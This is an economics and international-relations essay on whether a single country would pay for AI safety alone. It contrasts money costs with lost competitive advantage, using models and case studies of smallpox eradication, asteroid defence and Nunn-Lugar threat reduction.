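# Paying money versus giving up advantage when one country protects everyone from catastrophe

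## When one country pays for protection that everyone shares

A public good is something that its supplier cannot stop anyone from enjoying, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Street lighting, lighthouses and clean air are the usual examples. A global public good has both properties across national borders. If one country deflects an asteroid headed for Earth, it saves every country and cannot exclude those that did nothing to help.

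Because people can enjoy a public good without paying for it, each has a reason to free-ride, or leave the paying to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that produce this incentive: each person's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a contribution probably costs the contributor more than it returns to them, and one person's choice has little effect on what the others do. Someone in this position can reason that if the others supply the good, she will get it for nothing, and if they don't, her own contribution won't produce it, so she keeps her money. If most people reason this way, too little of the good is produced, or none at all, and they may all end up worse off than if everyone had paid. A government can solve this problem within a country by taxing people, but no equivalent authority can tax countries.

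The same entry distinguishes contributing by giving up resources (volunteering for military service, say) from contributing by restraint (limiting pollution, say). Vilfredo Pareto observed in 1916 that everyone gains if everyone refrains from some act, but that a single person who does it anyway causes the community very slight harm and makes a much larger private gain. In a group of two or three rivals, the harm from one defector may be considerable. But so small a group can agree more easily, as David Hume observed of two neighbours who want to drain a meadow they share.

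### A member that gains enough to pay the whole bill

Free-riding does not always stop a good from appearing, because one member of the group may want it badly enough to buy it for everybody. The economist Mancur Olson, who published the first book-length study of the free-rider problem in 1965, called a group with at least one such member a privileged group. Suppose a shared defence costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world:

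- If $30 billion of that benefit goes to one large country, it can pay the whole bill and still come out $20 billion ahead.
- If twenty equal countries get $5 billion each, none of them will pay $10 billion alone, even though the world would gain ten times the cost.

Let $C$ be the cost of the good, $V_g$ its value to the whole group, and $F_i$ the fraction of that value that goes to member $i$. Member $i$ gains $V_i = F_i V_g$, so paying alone is worthwhile when $V_i > C$, or equivalently when $F_i > C/V_g$. The large country's fraction is 0.3, well above the threshold $C/V_g = 0.1$. Paying alone is not worthwhile for a country that gets a twentieth of the benefit, because its fraction is only 0.05.

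The more a disaster would cost the world, the smaller the share of the loss a country needs to bear before paying for everyone's protection by itself is worthwhile. Protection against catastrophe therefore looks like something a single country might provide. If a disaster would otherwise cost the world $100 trillion, a country that bears only 1% of the loss gains $1 trillion by preventing it.

Olson claimed only that a privileged group will presumably get its good. Several members might each hold out, wrongly believing that another will pay, though he doubted that they would keep making this mistake forever. The payer also has no reason to buy the amount that would be best for everybody, since it stops when another unit would cost it more than it gains. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to military alliances and other international organisations,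 using data from NATO and the United Nations. They concluded that the members together spend too little and that the larger ones pay more than their proportional share. Zeckhauser (2015) later explained the intuition with two countries that face the same threat and have the same income per head. If one is twice as big, it gets twice the benefit from each extra unit of protection.

Olson placed what he called the intermediate group below the privileged group. No member gains enough to pay for the shared good alone, but the group is small enough that each member notices what the others do. Such a group may get the good if its members coordinate to some degree, but it certainly won't otherwise.

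### Five kinds of global public good

Olson's test depends on how the benefit is divided. The economist Scott Barrett instead sorted global public goods by whose effort determines how much of the good the world gets. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reprinted his summary table of five types. The last column in this shortened version is an inference from the second.

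| Type | Supply depends on | Example | Can one country supply it alone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single best effort | The best single effort, by one country or a coalition | Asteroid defence | Yes |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication | No, though it can pay for work in other countries |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Slowing climate change | Only in part |
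| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | A ban on nuclear testing | No |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | A standard for measuring time | No, since a standard needs other users |

One country acting alone can fully provide only the single-best-effort good. In *Why Cooperate?*, a review of Barrett's book of the same name, Anomaly (2009) gives satellite navigation as a less dramatic example than asteroids. A country that builds the system for itself gains more than it spends, and others can use the signal too. He still expects some undersupply, because leaders would rather let another country pay if it can afford to.

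The other types need more than one willing country. Polio disappears only if every country gets rid of it, so a rich state can fund the campaign but cannot complete it through its own efforts at home. Smallpox eradication had the same structure. A country that pays most of the cost of a weakest-link good has still not supplied it alone, which matters when choosing precedents. Small countries matter much less for aggregate-effort goods. Anomaly points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to affect the climate much either way. But a large emitter that cuts its own emissions provides only its own portion of the protection.

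Mutual-restraint goods differ from the rest in a way that bears directly on AI. Barrett's table lists them as not needing financing or cost sharing. Under a nuclear test ban, a country gives up whatever testing a weapon would have been worth, rather than spending money as it would on a rocket. The difficulty is enforcement, which Barrett marks as challenging for mutual restraint but not normally for single-best-effort goods.

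### Where AI safety falls

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, train the most capable AI models. These frontier developers compete for customers and researchers, and their governments increasingly see a lead in AI (the time by which one competitor is ahead of the next) as a source of national power. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, note that the states with the most advanced AI are also strategic competitors. The catastrophe that worries people most is that a developer builds a system more capable than humans and cannot control it, which could lead to human extinction. Competition adds to the danger because a developer that fears losing the race may skip safety work that takes time.

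In its 2016 essay, AI Impacts applied Barrett's scheme to "friendly AI", meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, is safe, and serves humanity as a whole. It split this good into parts, one of which is the technical problem of giving such a system the intended values and keeping it under control. AI Impacts judged that this part, taken alone, is a single-best-effort good like asteroid defence, since a solution found in one country could protect all of them. It expected governments to make a substantial attempt at the technical problem, provided they were not racing each other.

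That condition is demanding, and the other part of the essay explains why it might fail. A government that controls a vastly superhuman system could use it to benefit its own country or political allies. Other governments would anticipate this, treat the project as a security threat, and hurry to build such a system first. AI Impacts therefore classed protection against one government seizing the benefits as a mutual-restraint good, and concluded that states developing AI would also need mutual restraint to avoid a harmful race. It suggested a treaty, or a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons.

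Two features of the essay limit how well it applies today. It assumed that governments would run AI development, but companies still do most of it. And the kind of restraint it classified first was restraint in using a finished system for national gain, which differs from pacing, or deliberately slowing the advance of the most capable systems. The essay's conclusion about racing extends naturally to pacing, but AI Impacts did not work out what a country would lose by slowing down.

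Blomquist and colleagues later sorted AI safety work along similar lines. They classed breakthroughs in robustness or in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) as single best effort, shared standards for safety assessment as aggregate effort, and basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI as weakest link. They do not list mutual restraint, but elsewhere they describe a prisoner's dilemma in which each state is reluctant to invest in safety because its competitors might put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. So even safety work that looks like ordinary spending can weaken a state's competitive position somewhat, if the money and researchers would otherwise have gone into keeping up.

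### The analogy and the objection to it

Great powers have sometimes paid alone for protection against catastrophes that threatened everyone, because their own share of the benefit was worth more than the cost. A leading AI power has a great deal to lose from an AI catastrophe, so by analogy it may also pay for AI safety on its own, without waiting for a treaty.

Blomquist and colleagues make a cautious version of this argument. They suggest that states may act as a privileged group on AI safety, for instance by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests "while maintaining their technological advantages". They also warn that great powers acting separately may intensify the race, and so reduce the benefit of what each does alone. The quoted phrase is where the trouble lies. If a state can make AI safe and keep its whole advantage, the analogy with asteroids is a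 good one. Opponents of the analogy doubt that it can, and one can set out their objection in four steps:

1. When countries paid alone for shared protection in the past, they spent modest sums of money and did not have to restrain themselves.
2. AI safety requires restraint.
3. Restraint by one party costs that party more than spending does, and protects the world less.
4. So the precedents give little reason to expect one country to supply AI safety alone.

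Premise 1 is a claim about history. Evidence that a country had paid a very large bill alone would weaken it, and so would evidence that a country had held itself back while its rivals did not. The second would weaken it more, because the objection treats that kind of sacrifice as unprecedented.

Premise 2 is too strong if it covers everything called AI safety. On AI Impacts' classification, a state could in principle fund the technical research by itself, as it would fund a telescope that looks for asteroids. The premise is much more plausible for pacing, and for any safety measure that delays a release or takes scarce computing power away from the next model. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of the needed protection comes from pacing and these other measures.

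Premise 3 contains two claims, one about cost and one about protection, and either could be true without the other. The claim about cost doesn't settle much by itself. Under Olson's condition, a country will bear even a huge cost if its gain is larger, and a country that believes AI could kill its whole population has an enormous gain to weigh against losing a few months' lead. The claim about protection is more serious. When one country pays to deflect an asteroid, its rivals don't speed the asteroid up. But if the leading AI developer stops for six months, its competitors can use that time to catch up, and if they build the same dangerous system, the developer will have given up its position while delaying the danger very little.

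Olson's own work supports both sides of this. He thought that groups of rivals behave differently from groups that share a benefit without being rivals. Firms in a market all gain from a high price, but each would be glad to see the others go out of business. Keeping the price up together also usually requires every firm to take part. Members of an alliance don't want to be rid of each other, and they can manage without a few contributors. AI powers seem to be in both situations, since they all want to avoid catastrophe but are also competing for the lead.

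Yet Olson also showed that a big enough firm will restrict its output alone. Suppose a 1% cut in an industry's output raises the price by 4%, and ignore production costs. A firm with more than a quarter of the sales then gains by cutting back, even if no other firm does. By analogy, a sufficiently dominant AI power might benefit from slowing down alone. But the calculation assumes that other firms do not react. Whether this holds in AI is disputed, and a leader would benefit much less from slowing down if its competitors sped up.

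The conclusion in step 4 is only about what the precedents are evidence for. A leading power could still hold back alone for reasons that no precedent illustrates, such as a frightening accident in one of its own laboratories. And if no country gains enough to provide AI safety alone, the AI powers might still provide it together. They would then resemble Olson's intermediate group, which can get a shared good if its members coordinate, for example on a common rule that slows every competitor at once.

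## The difference between paying money and giving up advantage

A country pays money when the cost of protecting everyone leaves its position against its rivals nearly unchanged. If the United States spends a few billion dollars on a spacecraft that deflects an asteroid, China is no closer to overtaking it. A country gives up advantage when protecting everyone weakens that position. Halting AI training for six months might require little money, but a country with a nine-month lead would have only a three-month lead left if its rival kept training.

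One way to tell paying money from giving up advantage is to ask which losses would remain if the country had no rivals. Those losses count as money, and the rest are lost advantage. A pause in AI development also delays the medicines and revenue that better AI would have brought. The country would face this delay even without rivals, so it counts as money even though the country makes no payment.

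Restraint may also fail to protect the world, because rivals carry on. The delivered share is the fraction of the full protection that one party's action achieves once its rivals have responded. In environmental policy, for example, when some countries cut their production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, that production and use may shift to countries that have made no cuts. Barrett calls this leakage in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, and distinguishes it from free-riding because it undermines the efforts of even a country that is willing to act alone.

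A low delivered share and a loss of advantage can occur separately. A country that gives up a minor chemical industry may do little for the ozone layer, yet be no weaker against its military rivals. A country that shelves a dangerous weapon nobody else can build gives up a lot of leverage, but it protects the world from that weapon completely.

### When acting alone is worthwhile

A provider acts alone if

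$$d \times b > c + a,$$

where $b$ is its own benefit from full protection, $d$ is the delivered share, $c$ is the money cost and $a$ is the value of the advantage it loses. The benefit is an expected one, so a country that faces a 10% chance of losing 1,000 has $b = 100$. If $d = 1$ and $a = 0$, this is just Olson's condition for a privileged group. All four quantities are measured against what would have happened if the provider had done nothing.

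Suppose that $b = 100$ and $c = 2$, in any unit of value. These numbers are invented.

| Case | Delivered share $d$ | Lost advantage $a$ | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | 1 | 0 | 98 |
| Lost advantage alone | 1 | 30 | 68 |
| Weak delivery alone | 0.25 | 0 | 23 |
| Both together | 0.25 | 30 | −7 |

In this example, the two drawbacks together stop the country from acting alone, though neither would by itself. Either would be enough if it were more extreme, with $a$ above 98 or $d$ below 0.02. Rewriting the condition as $b > (c + a)/d$ shows why the combination is so much worse. When the delivered share is a quarter, each unit the country gives up, in money or advantage, requires four units of benefit. The country needs a benefit of more than 8 if it pays only money, and more than 128 if it also loses 30 in advantage. With full delivery, a benefit of just over 32 would be enough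 to make up for both.

The threshold of 128 is only 28% above the benefit assumed in the table, so a government that refused to act alone would decide to act if it raised its estimate of the danger by a third. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by far more than a third.

Higher stakes don't always make acting alone more attractive, though. If rivals respond to a pause by speeding up so much that the danger increases, the delivered share $d$ is negative, and a larger $b$ makes acting alone even less attractive. But Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts $d$ at 27% for one AI company that slows drastically while its two rivals respond as they like.

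### How high the stakes must be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for a state to pause while its rival races. Two states compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every economically relevant field. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and $1 - W$ if its rival wins safely, where $W$ runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose $C$. Pausing makes a state less likely to win, but a winner that paused always keeps control, while a winner that raced keeps control with probability $s = 0.85$.

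A state pauses alone if

$$C \ge \frac{sW}{1-s}\left(e^{(1-s)/\sigma}-1\right)(1-P)-1,$$

where $P$ is its chance of winning when both states choose the same policy and $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Take two evenly matched states, with $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. The formula gives a threshold of about 8.9, so losing control must be nearly nine times as bad as a safe win is good. If the rival pauses too, the corresponding threshold is only about 1.6. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from pausing alone, and a state that refuses to do so may still be glad to join a common pause.

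The threshold for a solo pause depends heavily on the advantage a state would lose. Lowering $W$ to 0.7 reduces the threshold from 8.9 to 5.9. At $W = 0$, a state pauses alone however small $C$ is, even though its rival keeps racing and most of the danger remains, much as in the third row of the table above. The threshold also depends on which state is ahead. With $W$ back at 1, it is about 1 for a state that would win nine times in ten if both raced, and nearly 17 for its rival. The leader might then pause while the laggard keeps racing.

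The threshold for a strong leader is probably too low for a real halt. In the model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and this leader would do so about two times in three. That fits a slower, more careful project better than one that has stopped. The game also has only one round, so the laggard cannot gradually close the gap.

Roussel and colleagues also vary $C$ while holding $W$ fixed, but the two may not be independent. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that states have a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and that the risks of war and loss of control are highest in that same situation. They conclude that states would do better to cooperate. This connection is also a problem for a country acting alone, because the technology that raises $b$ also raises $a$. In the invented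 example, suppose that $a$ is always 30% of $b$ instead of a fixed 30. With a delivered share of 25%, the country then loses by acting alone at every level of stakes. If $a$ is 20% of $b$, it gains once $b$ exceeds 40. The result depends on how fast the value of the lead grows compared with the protection the country actually gets.

### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

The size of $a$ depends on how much a country minds its rival's progress, which international relations scholars have long disputed. Structural realists hold that states care mainly about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others. Neoliberal institutionalists hold that states focus on their own absolute gains, which leaves more room for cooperation. *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (Grieco, 1988), a realist critique of the institutionalist view, argues that states want to survive and are therefore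 acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities (quoted in Open University teaching material). The same material notes that China or the United States might forgo gains from trade for fear of the other's gains in security.

Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) traces this concern to the constraints that states face, instead of assuming it as a fixed preference. On this view, a country should mind a rival's gain when the rival can use it to do harm. A gain in cyberwarfare may therefore matter a great deal, while an equally large gain in weather forecasting may matter little. In the model from Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), arms also influence how states settle their disputes, so a weaker state can lose something even without a war. If a lead in AI works the same way, $a$ includes the worse bargains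 a country would have to accept after losing that lead.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less when there are more competitors or when the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Mosher (2003) disputes the claim about the number of competitors because states compare percentage gains and new states usually come from the breakup of old ones. Competition between the United States and China is close to the two-state case, in which both realists and Snidal expect relative gains to matter. But if both countries fear catastrophe enough to prefer pausing whenever the other pauses, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and Snidal's argument implies that relative gains matter much less.

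The contrast between absolute and relative gains can be misleading. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post that discusses a dispute between India and China, points out that dividing a good is always relative, since whatever one side keeps the other doesn't get. A technological lead is relative by definition. If the leader loses two months of it, its rival comes two months closer, whichever kind of gain either side cares about, so the argument is really about how much those two months are worth.

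*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as $m_i - \psi m_j$, where $m_i$ is its own AI capability, $m_j$ is its rival's, and the rivalry coefficient $\psi$ measures how much the rival's capability hurts. The paper concludes that a country which pauses alone loses relative security if its rival keeps racing. The pause isn't responsible for progress the rival would have made anyway, so the lost advantage is the capability the country forgoes plus $\psi$ times the extra capability its rival gains because of the pause. If the leader forgoes 3 units by pausing and the rival gains 1 extra unit by hiring researchers who leave, the lost advantage is $a = 3 + \psi$. The formula has no term for the harm of a catastrophe, so it can't show whether a pause is worth the lost advantage.

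Governments may overestimate $a$. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they find lagging behind a rival unacceptable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that cooperation would reduce both this risk and the chance that the opponent gains a decisive advantage. If they are right, governments have less reason to fear being overtaken than the usual picture of a race implies. But their argument is about cooperation, so a country that slows down alone cannot count on it.

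Gan's model of three competing AI companies compares lost advantage with ordinary free-riding. Each company accepts a month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) by about 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the commercial prize and 0.25 from a preference for earlier profits. Only 0.5 points come from the free-rider problem, which arises because each company counts just a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Gan set the strength of the competition to make the companies put half of their computing power into research, so these figures don't measure how much real companies value winning. They do show that a company could be willing to bear its share of a shared burden and still refuse to fall behind.

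### Hard cases

Most real safety measures require a country to spend some money and give up some advantage, so the distinction is one of degree. The fraction $a/(a + c)$ is a natural measure of how much of the sacrifice is lost advantage. It is near 0 for asteroid defence and about 94% for the pause in the invented example. Even ordinary spending raises this fraction when the sums are very large, because a country that spent a tenth of its national income on protecting the world would have much less left for its army.

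**Spending on scarce inputs.** Training AI models takes specialised chips and expert researchers, and spending more money does not quickly increase the supply of either. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research, so any share that goes to safety comes out of the other two. If it comes out of serving customers, the company loses revenue, which is mostly a money cost. If it comes out of capability research, the company slows itself down, which is a form of restraint even though its accounts show only spending on safety.

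The restraint needed can be small. Companies in the model start with 50% of their computing power in research and 5% in safety, and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By Gan's formula, doubling the safety share at the expense of research delays a company by about 18 days, or a tenth of a six-month lead. The delay is short partly because Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of progress. If a government instead outbids a foreign rival for chips and uses them for safety research, it may even strengthen its relative position. Over several years, factories can make more chips and universities can train more researchers, so a country can expand safety research more by spending money and less by giving up advantage.

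Suppose a company pays $20 million for a safety test and has to hold back its next model for three months until the results arrive. Its accounts show only the $20 million, but if it had a six-month lead, losing half of that lead may hurt it more than spending the money. If it had run the test alongside work it was already doing, it would have spent the money but kept almost all of its lead.

Money can also buy restraint from others. According to Barrett, payments under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, changed the problem from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs. Buying restraint is much harder between AI rivals, because a government that believes its survival depends on the race will demand a large payment to give up its place in it. Barrett also warns that payments do almost nothing to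 solve the enforcement problem.

Spending on monitoring might do more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause together and pay to check on each other. In the main example, they can sustain the pause for 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. Because both have stopped, neither falls behind a rival that is still advancing. But the stronger country still loses some advantage, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. After two years, the weaker country could catch up by cheating in under 6 months, down from 12 at the start, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

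A company that promises not to train a model it never planned to build gives up no advantage and adds no protection. Barrett considers a similar explanation for why countries nearly always comply with treaties, which is that they may sign only those they would have been happy to follow anyway, though he thinks such analyses are incomplete. An act of restraint is therefore a useful precedent for pacing AI only if the country wanted what it gave up.

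A country that shares a safety technique may spend almost nothing and not slow its own work, yet lose advantage because the technique also improves its rival's systems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes two ways this could happen. Making a system safer may also make it more capable, or a rival may repurpose the technique to make its systems more suitable for deployment. The sharing country's loss is the rivalry coefficient $\psi$ times the rival's gain in capability, so it is zero if the country doesn't mind that gain and large if the country fears it. Sharing may still protect the world better than a pause that sets the country back as much, because sharing makes the rival's own systems safer, which a pause doesn't do.

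## What countries that paid alone actually spent

The objection's first premise is that countries which paid alone spent modest sums and did not restrain themselves. Three programmes are a good test of it: the campaign that eradicated smallpox, the American effort to find and deflect dangerous asteroids, and American payments to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union. The sums were small, but only in asteroid defence did one country come close to paying alone.

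| | Smallpox eradication | Asteroid defence | Cooperative Threat Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | A disease that killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967 | An asteroid hitting Earth | Soviet weapons leaking out of weak new states |
| Main payer | United States, on paper | United States | United States |
| Yearly cost to the US | About $2 million | About $300 million | $300–400 million |
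| Share of US federal spending | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.03% |
| What others contributed | Soviet vaccine, Swedish cash, the health budgets of infected countries | European spacecraft, observatories abroad | The weapons themselves, and later money from allies |
| Advantage the US gave up | None | None | Possibly some, if aid freed Russian military funds |

Each percentage is the yearly cost as a share of total federal spending (about $158 billion in 1967, $7 trillion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 1992).

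### Smallpox eradication

By 1967 rich countries had eliminated smallpox at home, but people in developing countries were still dying of it and travellers could bring it back. The World Health Organization began an intensified eradication programme that year, and the last endemic case occurred in 1977. The Soviet Union had proposed eradication in 1958. According to CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from a Washington think tank, the United States at first neglected the plan because it was a Soviet initiative and might compete with the malaria campaign the United States favoured. So rivalry helped delay even a programme that needed little money and no sacrifice of advantage.

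*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter in WHO's official history of the smallpox campaign, puts international spending from 1967 to 1979 at about $98 million, roughly twice the original forecast. Its donor list shows $25.0 million from the United States, $15.7 million from Sweden and $8.8 million from the Soviet Union. CSIS gives a higher American figure of $32 million, perhaps partly because the donor list leaves out the American share of WHO's regular budget. *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, estimates that the infected countries spent another $200 million themselves. The United States therefore paid between a quarter and a third of the international bill, and 8 to 11% of the combined total.

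Before eradication, smallpox cost the United States about $150 million a year, mostly for vaccination and the work people missed because of it. In *Eradication versus control* (2004), Barrett converts this into a present value of about $5 billion at a 3% discount rate. The whole international programme cost about $100 million, so the United States would have gained fifty times its outlay by paying for all of it. In Olson's terms, a country needed only about 0.2% of the world's benefit to make paying alone worthwhile, and the United States got about 11%.

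The ratio of fifty to one holds only if the campaign was certain to work, and officials had good reason to doubt this. Earlier attempts to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had failed, and the malaria campaign was going badly. The saving may also have been smaller, since CSIS puts American spending on smallpox control at only $15–20 million a year. At $15 million a year, the present value of the saving falls to $500 million, still five times the international bill. But if officials also thought the campaign had only a one in seven chance of success, the expected benefit was about $71 million, too little to justify paying the whole bill alone.

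Doubts about success can't explain the later shortages of money, though. In July 1975, when the campaign was close to its goal, the programme's staff estimated that they would be $2.85 million short over 1975–1977. By the $150 million estimate, the United States was losing that much to smallpox precautions every week. By February 1976 Ethiopia was the only country with known cases, yet the programme's director, D. A. Henderson, warned that money for Ethiopia would run out in April or May. The official history reports that staff had to make personal and often repeated appeals for every contribution. Barrett calls the financing "miserly" and notes that other countries, especially Sweden, had to fill the gap. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) concludes that theory gave no reason to expect free riding here, and that eradication nevertheless "very nearly failed".

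One possible explanation is that too many countries could afford to be the sole payer. At a discount rate of 3%, a programme that cost $98 million was worth buying for any country that would save more than about $3 million a year. Keeping smallpox out plausibly cost industrialised countries roughly 25 cents per person a year, in which case every one with more than 12 million people would have saved enough. Each could reasonably wait for another to pay. Enough of them paid in the end, but they came close to waiting too long. The problem should be smaller when only one or two countries can provide the protection.

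Whether the United States was the main payer depends on how donated vaccine is valued. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses between 1958 and 1979, compared with just over 190 million from the United States. Donors valued their own donations, at an average of $17 per thousand doses, but production in industrialised countries cost $30–40 per thousand in the early 1970s. Even if only half of the Soviet doses fell within the years of the intensified programme, they would have cost $21–28 million to make at those prices, about as much as the entire American contribution.

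Much of the $200 million from infected countries, by contrast, may not have been an extra cost of eradication. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of what malaria campaigns can learn from smallpox, quotes Henderson's view that most of these countries spent little more on eradication than they were already spending to control the disease. The money was still necessary, because vaccine was useless without local health workers to give it.

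Neither superpower gave up an advantage by helping. CSIS says the Soviet Union used the programme to challenge American influence at WHO and to display its success against the disease. The United States wanted to repair its image during the Vietnam War and win influence in newly independent countries. Both also shared technical knowledge by working with three other countries on a manual that explained how to make and test the vaccine. A healthier population in India or Ethiopia threatened neither superpower, so sharing this knowledge did not count as a lost advantage, as it would have if better vaccine had made a rival more dangerous.

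Eradication had one delayed strategic drawback. Ending vaccination made the world more vulnerable to a deliberate release of the virus, and some countries have since stockpiled vaccine in case that happens. Miller and colleagues judge that this reduces the benefit of eradication but leaves the economics favourable. All countries that stopped vaccinating share this vulnerability, so it did not shift the balance between the two main contributors.

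### Asteroid detection and deflection

An asteroid large enough to destroy a city could hit any country, and one large enough to disrupt farming worldwide would harm all of them. NASA, the American space agency, has paid for most of the work on this threat. In September 2022, its DART mission deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that was no danger to Earth, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. The mission cost roughly $325 million. NASA is now building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for dangerous asteroids.

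NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists planetary defence spending of about $300–350 million a year during construction of the NEO Surveyor telescope and $74–84 million a year afterwards. The telescope accounts for more than 85% of spending in the construction years. Four of its yearly figures add up to about $865 million, so the telescope and DART together cost somewhat more than a billion dollars. In May 2026 a congressional committee provided $283.7 million to keep the telescope's launch on schedule (American Geophysical Union, 2026), a little over 1% of the $24.4 billion that Congress had approved for NASA in the previous budget.

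The benefit to the United States is harder to estimate than for smallpox, because asteroids were not already costing anyone money every year. If an impact would cost the country one year of output, about $30 trillion, then spending $300 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of such an impact by 1 in 100,000. That is a demanding condition, since impacts on a global scale are probably several times rarer than this. If the loss is instead measured by deaths, with one American in ten killed and each life valued at $10 million, close to the values that American agencies use, it comes to $340 trillion. The required reduction is then only about 1 in 1.1 million. The programme can therefore easily be worth its cost to the United States alone, mostly because of the deaths it could prevent.

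Even at this price, funding is not guaranteed. *Deja vu*, a Space.com article on the 2027 budget request, reports that the White House asked for only $18.8 billion for all of NASA, and that advocates feared dozens of missions would be disrupted or cancelled. According to The Space Review, a member of Congress asked at an earlier House hearing whether NASA should spend more on asteroid defence "given the catastrophic risk to our country and civilization". Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* reports that a NASA official told the hearing NEO Surveyor should be ready to launch by 2028 if it gets the money it needs.

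Other countries contributed here too. Italy supplied a small spacecraft that photographed the DART impact, the European Space Agency launched its Hera probe in 2024 to examine the result, and observatories in many countries track asteroids. But the United States could have run DART and could build NEO Surveyor without these partners, and it didn't make its spending conditional on theirs. Of the three programmes, this one best fits Olson's privileged group.

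The United States has also given up no advantage over its rivals by funding asteroid defence. If the spending has changed the country's position at all, it has probably strengthened it. The money mostly pays American engineers to build spacecraft and sensors, and the ability to steer a probe into a small target millions of kilometres away is useful to a military power.

So far, however, the United States has paid only for a search and a test. No government has yet had to deflect an asteroid on course to hit Earth. Doing so might require several launches at short notice and cost far more than DART. It might also raise questions such as who is responsible if a failed deflection moves the point of impact from one country to another. The precedent therefore shows that a country will pay a small amount to protect everyone. It is weaker evidence about who would pay for an actual deflection, although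 a country that expected to be hit would presumably accept a high price.

### Paying to disarm a former enemy

When the Soviet Union broke up in late 1991, Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited thousands of nuclear weapons. A failed coup that summer had already made American officials doubt whether anyone would keep them secure. In November 1991 Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme through an amendment named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The United States paid to destroy weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them, store nuclear material safely, and prevent weapons expertise from spreading.

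The Defense Department's part of this work cost about $300–400 million a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003). That comes to roughly $4–5 billion over the twelve budget years to 2003. The effort later grew to more than $1 billion a year across three departments, according to the Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. It was by far the most expensive of the three programmes, but $400 million was just over 0.1% of the American defence budget in the early 1990s.

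If a stolen warhead exploding in an American city would cost the country $1 trillion, spending $400 million a year on the programme breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of such an explosion by 1 in 2,500. The former Soviet Union was so disorderly in 1992 that the programme could easily have achieved more than that. This estimate leaves out the benefit of destroying missiles that Moscow could have fired at the United States.

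The United States supplied most of the outside money in the first decade, but it did not provide the protection alone. In 2002 the G8, a group of eight large economies, promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States. The recipients contributed by giving up weapons. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus surrendered all the nuclear weapons on their territory. The protection depended on both the money and this surrender of military power. A leading power can buy restraint in this way only if a rival is willing to sell it. In the 1990s the sellers were poor, their economies were collapsing, and many of the weapons were expensive to maintain.

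*Advantage.* This is the only one of the three cases with a serious claim that the payer weakened itself. *Nunn-Lugar Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that American aid had eased the Russian military's budget problems and so freed money for the war in Chechnya and for modernising its forces. It urged Congress to end the funding. Some members of Congress also questioned Russia's political and financial commitment to the projects, asked whether every project served American security, and wanted to make the aid conditional on changes in Russian military and foreign policy.

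Opponents of such conditions replied that they would backfire, because Russia would refuse the money, keep its nuclear weapons and continue the policies that the critics disliked. The House debated the question at length when considering funding for 1997, but the final law did not include the conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, in the years leading up to 2003 Congress approved almost everything the administration requested.

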